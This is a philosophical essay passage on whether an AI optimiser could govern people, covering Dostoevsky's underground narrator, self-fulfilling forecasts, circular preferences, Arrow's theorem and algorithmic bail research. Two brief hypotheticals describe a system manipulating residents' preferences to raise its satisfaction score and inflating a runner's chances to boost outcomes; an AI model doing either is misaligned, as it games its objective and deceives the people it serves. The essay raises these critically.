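The narrator also claims that no table of human actions could stay accurate once the people in it had seen it. He is right in a simple case, where a man facing two doors has decided to do the opposite of whatever he is told he will do. If a forecaster shows him a card with "left" on it, he goes right, and vice versa. Every forecast he sees will be wrong, however much the forecaster knows about him.

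But the forecaster can show the man a false prediction and keep her real one private. Knowing that he is a contrarian, she seals a slip reading "right" in an envelope, then shows him a card reading "left". His contrariness makes him perfectly predictable. The narrator's objection depends on the tables being published in books that anyone can consult, as they are in his story. A system that forecasts people's behaviour without revealing the results avoids the problem.

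The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that keeping a forecast secret is not enough to stop a contrarian from defying it, because a contrarian who knows everything the forecaster knows could work it out. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year that this requires both of them to finish their calculations. Each has to allow for all of the other's thinking, so there may be no amount of time that is enough for both. In practice, a person is unlikely to have nearly as much computing power as the system forecasting their behaviour.

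Published forecasts can also come true even when people react to them, as two papers independently proved in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered forecasts such as crop prices, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and so bring the price down. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead some voters to join the winning side and others to help the underdog. In both papers, the actual result depends on the forecast, and the question is whether some forecast equals the result it produces.

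Suppose that 60 per cent of voters would choose candidate A if there were no forecast, and that for every point by which a forecast puts her above 50 per cent, she loses 0.3 points to sympathy for her opponent. A pollster who publishes 60 will be wrong, because her vote will drop to 57. But if he publishes 57.7, she loses 2.3 points and receives 57.7 per cent. The two papers show that there is always a forecast that will be accurate once published, provided that the result stays within fixed limits, as a vote share must, and that small changes in the forecast never make the result jump. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single percentage, this means that a continuous line from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

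No forecast can stay accurate once the man at the doors has seen it, because he switches completely from one door to the other when the card changes from "left" to "right". If the card gave only probabilities, and he became steadily less likely to go left as the stated chance of his doing so rose, a forecast of 50 per cent could be accurate, though nobody would learn much from it.

A crowd of contrarians is easier to predict than a single one. Suppose a town with two bridges publishes the share of drivers it expects on the north one. Each driver avoids the north bridge if the forecast exceeds his limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. A forecast of 70 per cent will leave only 30 per cent of drivers on the north bridge, but a forecast of 50 per cent will be exactly right, even though every driver used it to decide. An AI system running the town's traffic needs to know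 only how many drivers take each bridge. The narrator's tables could therefore fail to predict his own choices while the palace still ran smoothly on averages.

These theorems offer planners limited reassurance. They show that a self-consistent forecast exists, but a forecaster must know how people will respond in order to find it. There may also be several such forecasts. If voters like to back a winner, forecasts of 40 per cent and 60 per cent of the vote might each come true once published, so by deciding which to publish, the forecaster would be choosing the result as well as predicting it. The narrator has more reason to worry about that choice than about a prediction of what he was going to do anyway.

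### What people pay to keep control

Experiments can measure whether people value choice apart from what it gets them, and how much. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did so in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They paired participants as principals and agents, and each principal could keep the right to make a decision about a shared project or hand it to the agent. Whoever held the right chose between a version of the project that was better for the principal and one that was better for the agent, and also decided how much costly effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success. Each principal stated the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the decision.

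At that level, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her. Bartling, Fehr and Herz then turned the two situations into lotteries with the same chances and payments but no decision right, and asked the principals how much each lottery was worth to them. Principals who cared only about money would have valued the two equally. On average, the principals valued the lottery that corresponded to giving up control about 17 per cent more, so they had been sacrificing that much to stay in charge. A large majority placed some positive value on the decision right itself. Because each participant valued both lotteries, a dislike of risk cannot easily explain the gap.

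In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler asked participants to choose whether their payment would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Participants also reported how likely they thought each of them was to be right. Based on those reports, people interested only in money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions, but participants did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to control the outcome. Because the comparison uses participants' stated beliefs, overconfidence does not explain the difference unless they were more confident than they reported.

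Both experiments support the narrator against Chernyshevsky on one point. People knowingly give up money for control, so a list of what they value would be incomplete if it included only money. But the narrator claims that people will sacrifice prosperity, peace and even reason in order to choose, whereas the participants behaved as though control were worth perhaps a tenth or a sixth of what they stood to earn. A planner could take a preference of that size into account. Small sums in a laboratory may be a poor guide to what someone would give up to choose a spouse or a religion, which could be far more.

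Neither experiment tested caprice either. Nobody chose a worse answer just to be perverse, and people who bet on themselves were still trying to win. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel later ran an experiment to separate the possible reasons for valuing a decision right, and found that a wish to keep other people from interfering mattered more than a wish for freedom of choice or for power over others. This is closer to the man with his tongue out than to the diner with the long menu. The experiment doesn't show how people would feel about interference from a machine, which some might resent less than interference from a neighbour and others more.

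### Is the defiant man free?

Part II shows the narrator at twenty-four, already acting on the ideas he later sets out in Part I. Readers often overlook it and treat Part I as a complete philosophy. He spends a long time plotting revenge on an officer who insulted him without noticing, and finally takes it by bumping into him in the street. The officer pays no attention, and the narrator goes home singing Italian arias. He invites himself to a dinner for a former schoolmate he despises, quarrels with the guests, then marches up and down the room for three hours, stamping his boots, to prove he can do without them. Later he persuades a young prostitute, Liza, to hope for a better life. When she comes to him for help and ends up comforting him, he pushes a five-rouble note at her to humiliate her, and she throws it down and leaves.

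Young argues in *Russian thought lecture 5* that the Underground Man is the opposite of free, even though he acts against his own interest throughout, which by his own theory should make him a model of freedom. By the time Liza offers him a way out of his isolation, he has left himself no choice but to reject her. He also depends completely on the people he claims not to need, since ignoring the other guests is pointless unless they notice.

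Young draws on Joseph Frank, Dostoevsky's biographer, who thought the narrator's ideas come from accepting Chernyshevsky's kind of reason, not from rejecting reason as readers had supposed. In Frank's view, the narrator accepts the doctrine that the laws of nature determine everything people do, and follows it to conclusions that Chernyshevsky preferred to ignore. If nobody is responsible for anything, there is no one to forgive or blame, and only spite remains. The narrator's defiance is then another effect of the laws he is complaining about.

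How far this counts against the argument in Part I depends partly on whose argument it is. Scanlan, in *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky's Notes from Underground*, points out that readers of the fiction must work out which of the characters' statements Dostoevsky accepted. John Farrell thinks the case against utopia is Dostoevsky's own, even though he gave it to a strange character. According to *Ingratitude and the Underground*, Scanlan's later work explains the character's strangeness, because a believable and thoroughly unpleasant egoist is a good way to show what egoism looks like outside Chernyshevsky's novel.

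On Frank's reading, the narrator can no longer treat defiance as proof of freedom, because a man who must do the opposite of every plan is as easy to steer as one who must obey. But part of the narrator's case against Chernyshevsky survives. Chernyshevsky predicted that enlightened people would be content in the palace, and someone who wrecks it disproves that prediction whether he acts freely or cannot help himself. The narrator may not be typical, as Young observes, but a small number of people like him could do a lot of damage.

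Premise 4 is weakened more, because if caprice is a compulsion that leaves a man alone and sick in a cellar, a planner could reasonably regard it as an illness, and offering to cure him would look like kindness. The narrator's defence of individuality would need a better example than himself.

Dostoevsky seems to have had an ideal in mind. He complained to his brother that the "swinish censors" had let his narrator mock and blaspheme but had cut the passage where he deduced from all this the need for faith and Christ. John Farrell reconstructs the missing ideal from *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions*, Dostoevsky's account of his European travels, published the year before. It calls a "completely unforced sacrifice of oneself for the sake of all" the highest development of personality. A person who dies for others gives up nearly everything on the gentlemen's list, as the capricious man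 might, but does so for a reason, and the sacrifice would not be a gift if anyone had arranged it. On this view, people's ability to make choices that are really their own is worth protecting, and putting out one's tongue is only the easiest way to use it. The narrator partly recognises this. At the end of Part I, after praising his life underground, he admits that he was lying and that he wants "something different, quite different", which he cannot find.

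## Contradiction within a person and between people

The Underground Man contradicts himself out of spite, but most people contradict themselves without spite. A diner may prefer fish to pasta, pasta to steak and steak to fish. A nurse may owe the same evening to her patients and to her child. The residents of a town may each know exactly what they want but want different things. People call all of these contradictions. An optimiser has to rank its options to pick the best one, and each kind of contradiction makes ranking difficult in a different way.

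### Preferences that run in a circle

The usual argument that the diner is irrational is called a money pump. Suppose he has fish. A waiter offers to replace it with steak for £1, and he accepts because he prefers steak. The waiter then offers to replace the steak with pasta, and the pasta with fish, each for another £1, and the diner accepts both times. He now has the fish he began with and is £3 poorer, and the waiter can start again.

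Sensible people can end up with circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When he tastes no difference, he prefers less sugar. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three because he has a sweet tooth. He therefore has a good reason to prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

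Other circular preferences disappear when somebody describes the options more carefully. Gustafsson considers a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. To this person, staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from simply staying at home, and the preferences are no longer circular once the two are listed separately. A planner that recorded both as "home" would report a contradiction created by its own labels. Gustafsson adds that such relabelling must have some limit, or no behaviour could count as inconsistent.

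A diner who knew that all three offers were coming could protect himself by reasoning backwards. He would swap pasta for fish at the last offer, so accepting the pasta would leave him with fish and £3 poorer. He prefers steak to fish, so he would buy the steak for £1 and refuse the pasta.

However, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that foresight is not enough. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the waiter first offers to go away and leave the diner with his fish for £1. If the diner refuses, the waiter will offer pasta for nothing, and if he refuses that, steak for nothing. Accepting any offer ends the matter. The diner knows that he would accept the steak if he refused the pasta, and he prefers pasta to steak, so he would accept the pasta. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him with pasta, and he would rather have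 fish, even at £1. So he pays £1 to keep the fish, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

He could also decide at the start to say no three times, and then do it. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, agrees that nobody can exploit such a person, but argues that rationality does not require this kind of resolve. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational. The diner still prefers the steak when it arrives, so keeping to his plan means acting against his own preference. If making the plan has changed his preference, he no longer has circular preferences and is no counterexample to the money-pump argument. The diner might reply that he cares about keeping to his plans. Gustafsson answers that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to stick to it, though many people who have given up smoking would disagree.

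Gustafsson thinks it irrelevant whether the diner will ever meet such a waiter, because a rational person should not need luck to avoid being harmed by their own preferences. He does not claim that circular preferences are likely to cost anyone money, so the money pump is a weak reason for interfering with anybody. A company that could detect circular preferences and exploit them through its offers would be a real danger, but a government could regulate the company and leave its customers as they are.

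The diner's preferences are a problem for a planner that scores options, even if nobody exploits him. His preferences run in a circle, so no formula can rank the three dishes without ignoring one preference. Whoever decides which preference to treat as a mistake also decides what he eats. If the planner ignores his preference for steak over fish, he gets fish. If it ignores fish over pasta, he gets pasta, and if it ignores pasta over steak, he gets steak.

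### Preferences with gaps

Often a person's preferences are incomplete without being circular. A man offered an apple or an orange may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. If he were indifferent, adding 10p to the apple would make him prefer that option, but if his preferences are incomplete, he may still prefer neither.

A trader could try to exploit him by swapping his apple for an orange and then offering the apple back for 10p. He has no preference against either swap, so he might accept both and end up with his own apple, 10p poorer. But he might just as well keep the orange, and then the trader makes no profit. He could also refuse the first swap, because he can see beforehand that it cannot get him anything he prefers to the apple and might lose him 10p. The diner was not free to choose differently, because at every step he strictly preferred the choice that led to his paying.

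Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme to catch people who are cautious in this way. The trader makes four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. Keep the apple and pay 10p.
2. Keep the apple and pay 20p.
3. Take the orange for nothing.
4. Take the orange and pay 10p.

At the last offer, the man might accept or refuse. At the third, the cautious choice is to take the orange, since refusing might leave him with the same orange and 10p less, and could not get him anything he prefers. The second offer is then a choice between the apple for 20p and the orange, and he might choose either. So at the first offer he pays 10p for his own apple, because he might otherwise pay 20p for it later.

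This argument needs more assumptions than the one against the diner. One is that the man's choice now should not depend on what he will do later, even if he is sure he would keep the apple at the end. Someone who sticks to a plan unless he actually prefers to abandon it will refuse all four offers and keep his apple and his money. Gustafsson accepts that this rule would defeat the scheme if rationality required people to follow it, but argues that rationality doesn't require this. Still, the man who follows the rule never has to act against a preference, unlike the diner, who did so when he refused the steak. The case for making people fill the gaps in their preferences is therefore weaker than the case for making them give up circular preferences.

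### Values that cannot all be honoured

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued, most directly in his 1988 lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, that the great goods cannot all be combined. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. He also thought spontaneity conflicts with organised planning. If he is right, no society could have every good in full, even in theory. He advised people to soften these conflicts where they can, strike balances, and treat no order of priorities as final.

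Berlin claims that people cannot have as much of every good as they would like, and that there is no common scale on which to weigh goods against each other. Only the second claim is a problem for an optimiser. The town with 100 hours a week could not have all the play, safety and output its people would like, but a planner with the right formula could still find the best timetable. If Berlin is right that there is no common scale, there is no right formula to give the planner. A critic might object that voters weigh liberty against equality whenever they choose a tax policy. Berlin would have agreed that they choose, but not that they have a common scale to settle the choice.

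Bernard Williams's 1965 essay *Ethical consistency* compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. A woman who thinks her train might leave at six or at seven, then learns that it leaves at six, drops the other belief and does not miss it. A woman who wants both to go to a party and to stay in may miss whichever she gives up. Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires, and that a person can reasonably feel regret even after making the right decision. He also complained that philosophers had neglected emotion, and held that what a person feels in a situation has a good deal to do with whether that person is admirable.

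Williams's main example is Agamemnon, who learns from a seer that his fleet cannot sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. He ought to do it as a commander but not as a father. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) explains that Williams did not regard this as a contradiction in Agamemnon's principles. If no goddess had been holding up the fleet, he could have been both a good commander and a good father. The nurse's case is the same, since she could have gone home if a colleague had been free.

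Two plausible rules still lead to a contradiction in her situation. If she ought to be with her patients and ought to be with her child, then it seems she ought to do both. But if people are obliged to do only what they can do, it is false that she ought to do both. Williams gave up the rule that combines duties. He would say that the nurse thinks she ought to do each, but does not think she ought to do both. Beirlaen objects that people need the rule elsewhere. A pacifist who must either fight or do civilian service, and who ought not to fight, has to combine these two duties to conclude that he ought to do civilian service. Beirlaen's solution is to combine duties only when a person can fulfil them together. On either view, the nurse's beliefs are consistent, and a planner has nothing in them to correct.

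Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. A chess player does not regret the good moves she passed over for a better one. Kahn (2011) begins his discussion in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy* with the difference between outweighing and cancelling a reason, which may supply part of the step. If the child's grandmother had come over for the evening, the nurse's reason to go home would have been cancelled. If the patients needed her more, her reason was outweighed but remained, because the child was still on her own.

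Suppose a hospital's scheduling system scores a nurse's evening on the ward at 10 and her evening at home at 7, so it assigns her to the ward. The system then has no use for the 7, because the evening at home is no longer an option. The nurse, however, thinks she owes her daughter something, and swaps a shift to take her out on Saturday. The system might approve the swap because the outing would make her daughter happy, but it would give a higher score to an outing for a neighbour's child who would enjoy it slightly more. To avoid this, a designer would have to include people's unmet duties in the score, and would do so only if they agreed with Williams that a duty can still matter after someone has chosen against it.

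### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues more directly that some choices do not fit on a scale. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and whether a career in accountancy is better or worse than one in skydiving. Many people would say that neither is better, but the two careers are not equal either. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make accountancy better than skydiving. Yet most people who were torn between the two would still be torn after the raise.

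Chang thinks the options can still be compared, and the blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) lists some of the steps in her argument. It begins with Talentlessi, an imaginary composer so bad that Michelangelo is clearly more creative. If Talentlessi improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart, it is hard to believe that any one step makes it impossible to compare him with Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls them "on a par".

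The tiny steps resemble the old puzzle about which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, and some critics think that words such as "better" are just vague in these cases. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness, and offers separate arguments against it. A planner would have much the same difficulty either way, because a precise number misrepresents a vague comparison as badly as it does parity.

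A careers service that ranks careers by a single score might give accountancy and skydiving 70 each. A pay rise that lifts accountancy to 70.1 would then be enough for the service to send every undecided school leaver into accountancy. If they had chosen for themselves, some would probably have picked each career. A system can therefore reduce variety without leaving out anything people value, by settling every close call the same way.

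Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that people have good reason to make decisions such as choosing a career themselves, because they develop their tastes and characters by choosing between reasonable options. He extends the point to judges. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe unwanted variation between judges as "noise", but Tasioulas thinks that some of it may be acceptable disagreement where no sentence is uniquely right. He acknowledges the opposing demand that courts treat like cases alike. The argument is more convincing for careers than for sentencing, because a school leaver who chooses skydiving is shaping her own life, whereas a defendant who serves two extra years because of which judge heard the case does not benefit from the judge's freedom to choose.

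### Several objectives without a total

A planner can compare careers without adding their scores into a single total. It could score accountancy at 9 for income and 2 for excitement, and skydiving at 3 and 9, and recommend one career over another only if it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on at least one. Neither career then beats the other. If a pay rise lifts accountancy's income score to 9.1, the better-paid version beats the original but still does not beat skydiving, which is the pattern Chang describes.

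This method can fail to rank options when it should. If Talentlessi wrote slightly better harp parts than Mozart and did everything else terribly, the method would rank neither composer above the other. To rank Mozart higher, the planner needs at least a rough idea of how much harp writing matters. That doesn't require an exchange rate between harp writing and other skills, and it can leave many close cases undecided.

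For many personal choices, the planner can stop there and let the school leaver decide, but somebody has to pick a single timetable for the town. A planner might report that 40 hours of output, 40 of safety and 20 of play offers more play than 45/45/10, but less output and safety. If the town follows 45/45/10, it gives up ten hours of play for five more hours each of output and safety, whether or not anyone has stated how much an hour of play is worth. The residents can still regret the lost play and choose differently next year.

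They may have a reason to be consistent within the same year. Suppose a government spends £5 million on a road barrier that will save one life, while refusing to fund hospital treatments that would save a life for every £1 million. Moving the money from the road to the hospital would save five people and lose one. Unlike the waiter's scheme, this kind of loss can happen to real governments, and a planner that compared the two departments could do a lot of good. The argument works because both departments are spending money to save lives. It offers little help with choices between lives and liberty, or between safety and play, which people may reasonably balance differently in a school and a prison.

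### People who disagree

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, if three residents each rank three uses for a vacant site, a majority might prefer the first use to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
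|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Playground | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Playground |
| Cleo | Clinic | Playground | Library |

Ana and Cleo prefer the playground to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Cleo prefer the clinic to the playground. The majority's preferences run in a circle, like the diner's, although no resident's do. Whatever the town builds, two of the three residents would rather have had something else. If the town votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

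Such cycles need not be common. If three voters each picked a ranking of three options at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 5.6 per cent. No cycle can occur when residents vote on how much to spend on the site, if each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. Under Arrow's theorem, no such rule can meet three further requirements at once: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's preferences always prevail.

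Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Awarding points avoids cycles but fails because the result between two options can depend on where people rank a third. Suppose two residents rank the library first, the clinic second and the playground third, while a third resident ranks the clinic first, the playground second and the library third. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the library and the clinic tie at 4. If the third resident then moves the playground below the library, the library wins by 5 to 4, even though nobody has changed their mind about the library and the clinic.

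An AI planner might escape Arrow's theorem by using more information than rankings contain. If it could tell that Cleo badly needs a clinic and that Ana only mildly prefers a playground, it could add up the strength of people's preferences. But it would need a common scale for comparing Ana's preferences with Cleo's. Rating everybody from 0 to 10 treats the calmest resident's 10 as equal to the most passionate resident's 10. That may be fair, but choosing this scale is a decision about fairness, which more data about Ana and Cleo would not settle.

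### Deciding what to aim for

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity thinks that decisions of this sort belong to politics. In *Governance of Algorithms* (2025), he accepts that algorithms can help governments assess policies and learn what people prefer, but argues that they are designed to reach a given goal and contribute little to choosing it. His example is the system that assigns pupils to New York City's schools, which can prioritise either families' individual preferences or a balanced social mix. There are good reasons for both, and he argues that the people affected have to debate which matters more, or what compromise to accept. On this view, an algorithm's exactness is out of place while people are still arguing about the goal.

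Innerarity also distinguishes what people want from what they want to want. A parent might apply to a school full of children like her own and also vote for a party that promises mixed schools. A system that learned only from applications would record her choice of school but miss her support for mixed schools. Her choices may be consistent, since she could think that mixed schools are better for everyone but see no point in being the only parent to act on it.

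One reply is that democracies already use mechanical procedures to settle their goals. A majority vote is an algorithm, and the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo shows that it is not a very reliable one. Citizens might vote to let an AI system weigh their stated views and set the balance between preference and social mix each year. This could be legitimate by Innerarity's standard, because he holds that a decision's legitimacy comes from the authority citizens give it, however good or bad it is. He would insist that citizens remain able to question and change the goals. That condition seems right, but it limits the use of such a system rather than ruling it out. The condition would also become harder to meet over time, as families bought houses and schools hired teachers expecting the system to stay.

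### What an optimiser has to settle

An optimiser that acts on a score has to leave one of the diner's circular preferences out of its own ranking, but the diner can still prefer steak to fish. It can leave gaps, conflicts of value and disagreements unsettled until it has to act, and often it can pass the decision back to the person concerned. It cannot pass back the decision about the vacant site in this way, because one building has to serve three people who want different things. Even then, Ben can still campaign for a library after the clinic opens, and the nurse can still regret the evening she missed.

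Coherence therefore gives premise 2 only limited support, since a planner with a consistent ranking can govern people who contradict themselves and each other. A greater danger comes from telling a system to maximise the number of satisfied people when it can also influence what they want. If the score is the number of residents who get their first choice, building the clinic scores 1. Building it and persuading Ana and Ben that they wanted a clinic all along scores 3, and costs less than putting up two more buildings. A designer could prevent this by scoring the result against what the residents wanted before the system spoke to them, but the system would then ignore Ana if she had thought it over and honestly changed her mind.

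## Error and the case for correcting it

The waiter who charged a diner £3 for his own fish was imaginary, but real mistakes are common in courts, shops and hospitals, and many of them hurt someone other than the person who makes them. These mistakes are the best reason to doubt premise 4, that the traits an optimiser would remove are essential or valuable. If most irrationality is just error, a society could be better off without it.

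### Judges and bail

In the United States, judges decide whether people who have been arrested wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested how well judges predict, using the records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, which is the risk New York law told judges to consider, from his age, charge and criminal record.

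The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, since courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. The two judges see similar defendants, so if the algorithm's remaining 80 miss fewer court dates than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better.

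Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm chose better than judges which defendants to jail before trial. In their policy simulation, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, but violent crime also fell, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

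Tasioulas defended some disagreement between judges by arguing that there may be no single right sentence. That defence is weaker for decisions about pretrial release, because whether a released defendant returns to court is a matter of fact.

No judge in the study used the algorithm, however, so the simulation cannot show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice. The simulation also has to assume that defendants whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved like similar defendants who were released. Judges may also care about things the algorithm did not predict, such as racial inequity or violent crime specifically. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for several of these and still found large gains.

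Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done at least as well by flipping a coin.

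The less skilled judges' mistakes look like ordinary human failings. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing that somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. They also did worse than a model built to predict their own decisions, which means many of them would have improved by following their usual habits every time.

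But the other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not use, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. A ban on overrides would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also stop the best judges from acting on factors the algorithm leaves out.

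Advice alone may change little. In a trial that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017, judges received a printed risk assessment in cases chosen more or less at random, according to A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. The assessment's recommendations did not make the judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) models how the design of such a trial can affect the way judges respond, so a court that used risk assessments in every case might get a different result.

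### Choice engines and aspirations

Bail judges make mistakes about other people, but people also make mistakes at their own expense. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that shoppers often lack information or suffer from biases, and so impose costs on their future selves. Economists call these costs "internalities". For example, a driver might choose a car because it is £1,000 cheaper, and then spend £300 a year more on fuel. After eight years, she would be £1,400 worse off.

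Sunstein proposes choice engines, AI systems that learn what a buyer cares about and recommend products accordingly. An engine could correct this driver's error by showing her the total cost of each car and listing first the one that is cheaper to run. He wants to preserve a good deal of freedom to choose, since people care about different things, so she could still buy the less efficient car simply because she liked the colour.

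In their workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) apply a similar thought to whole societies. They argue that training AI systems on people's ratings rewards failings that people themselves want to escape. For example, people say they want honesty, but give better ratings to answers that agree with them. A system that faithfully reflected human values would also have to reflect more harmful failings. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought taking a bribe was never justifiable, and a UNICEF estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in any given month.

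They propose that an AI system should aim to solve the user's problem competently, without ever sacrificing factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness. Once it meets these requirements, it should adapt to its users. They regard the choice between growth and conservation, or between individualism and collectivism, as a legitimate trade-off with no correct answer, and think most everyday disagreement is like this.

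The ban on dishonesty applies even to kind lies. People tend to overrate their own abilities, which can help them persist. A system scored only on outcomes would learn to exaggerate a beginner's chances in a marathon, because she trains harder when it does. Kazeev and Phan would let the system choose which encouraging facts to mention first, but not invent any.

One objection is that this floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply. The reply works better for accuracy than for lawfulness, because no measurement shows how much predictable rules should matter compared with loyalty to relatives. Kazeev and Phan also want systems to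 adopt local date formats and diets but not imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". They are presumably joking, but people who correct someone else's taste usually believe that common sense supports them.

Much of their argument can be true without weakening premise 4. They want machines that do not copy human flaws, which is different from wanting people without flaws. Their competent system takes its goal from the user, so if a man asks for the long way home, it should give him good directions for that route. Still, nobody should regret it if an optimiser reduced bribery or the beating of children, however common they are.

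### Errors that work

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many supposed biases are sensible ways of dealing with uncertainty. He judges a rule of thumb by how well it suits the environment in which people use it, which he calls its ecological rationality. A rule of thumb that ignores most of the available information and violates textbook principles of rational choice can still give better results than a method that uses all the information.

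One example is dividing savings equally among the available funds. Behavioural economists have called this naive because it ignores everything known about how the funds perform. Suppose a saver has two funds with independent returns. Each has a true average return of 5 per cent a year, with a typical swing, or standard deviation, of 20 percentage points. But in her ten years of records, fund A averaged 9 per cent and fund B 1 per cent.

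A standard optimiser that maximises return per unit of risk would use these averages to put 90 per cent of her money in A. Her expected return would still be 5 per cent, because A's record was luck. The standard deviation of her portfolio would be 20 × √(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 18.1 points. If she ignored the records and split the money equally, it would be 20 × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 14.1. The optimiser's portfolio therefore has 28 per cent more risk than the equal split, without raising her expected return.

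The same thing can happen with real markets. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with fourteen optimising methods on seven datasets, and found that none of the fourteen was consistently better. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of records to beat equal division. Equal division also does badly in some environments, such as when one of the two funds charges ruinous fees.

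Gigerenzer makes a similar argument about bail in *Psychological AI*. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, uses more than 130 variables but has predicted reoffending no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. He favours a method that selects a few useful predictors and rounds their weights to simple numbers, giving up precision to predict better.

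But how well untrained people compare with algorithms depends on the conditions. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the original comparison in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and again found that the two performed about equally well, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right, and judges seldom get such immediate feedback.

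The economist Lionel Page takes the defence further in his book *Optimally Irrational* (2022), arguing that many behaviours usually listed as biases are good solutions to problems people really faced, including getting on with others. Overconfidence, for example, may lead to some bad decisions but also help a person persuade others, so an experimenter who measures only the decisions will record it as a flaw.

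Evolutionary usefulness may explain why a behaviour exists without showing that it is good for the person who has it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that defending biases on evolutionary grounds wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but it can now lead someone with diabetes to eat food she wants to avoid.

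A behaviour can also suit one person's circumstances and harm everyone else. Kazeev and Phan describe the use of family connections to get jobs and public services as a rational adaptation to corrupt institutions. If one father refuses to use his connections, the only result may be that his son stays unemployed, but if every father uses them, the institutions stay corrupt.

Ecological rationality is therefore a reason to check whether an apparent error works before correcting it. That check would have protected the saver from an optimiser that was too confident in its data. It would not justify leaving alone the judges who jailed low-risk defendants after hearing bad news about somebody else, because their decisions worked badly in the environment where they made them.

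### Cake every night

To correct people's errors, a system has to identify which of their choices are errors, and that depends on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot establish what people want, however much of it the system observes.

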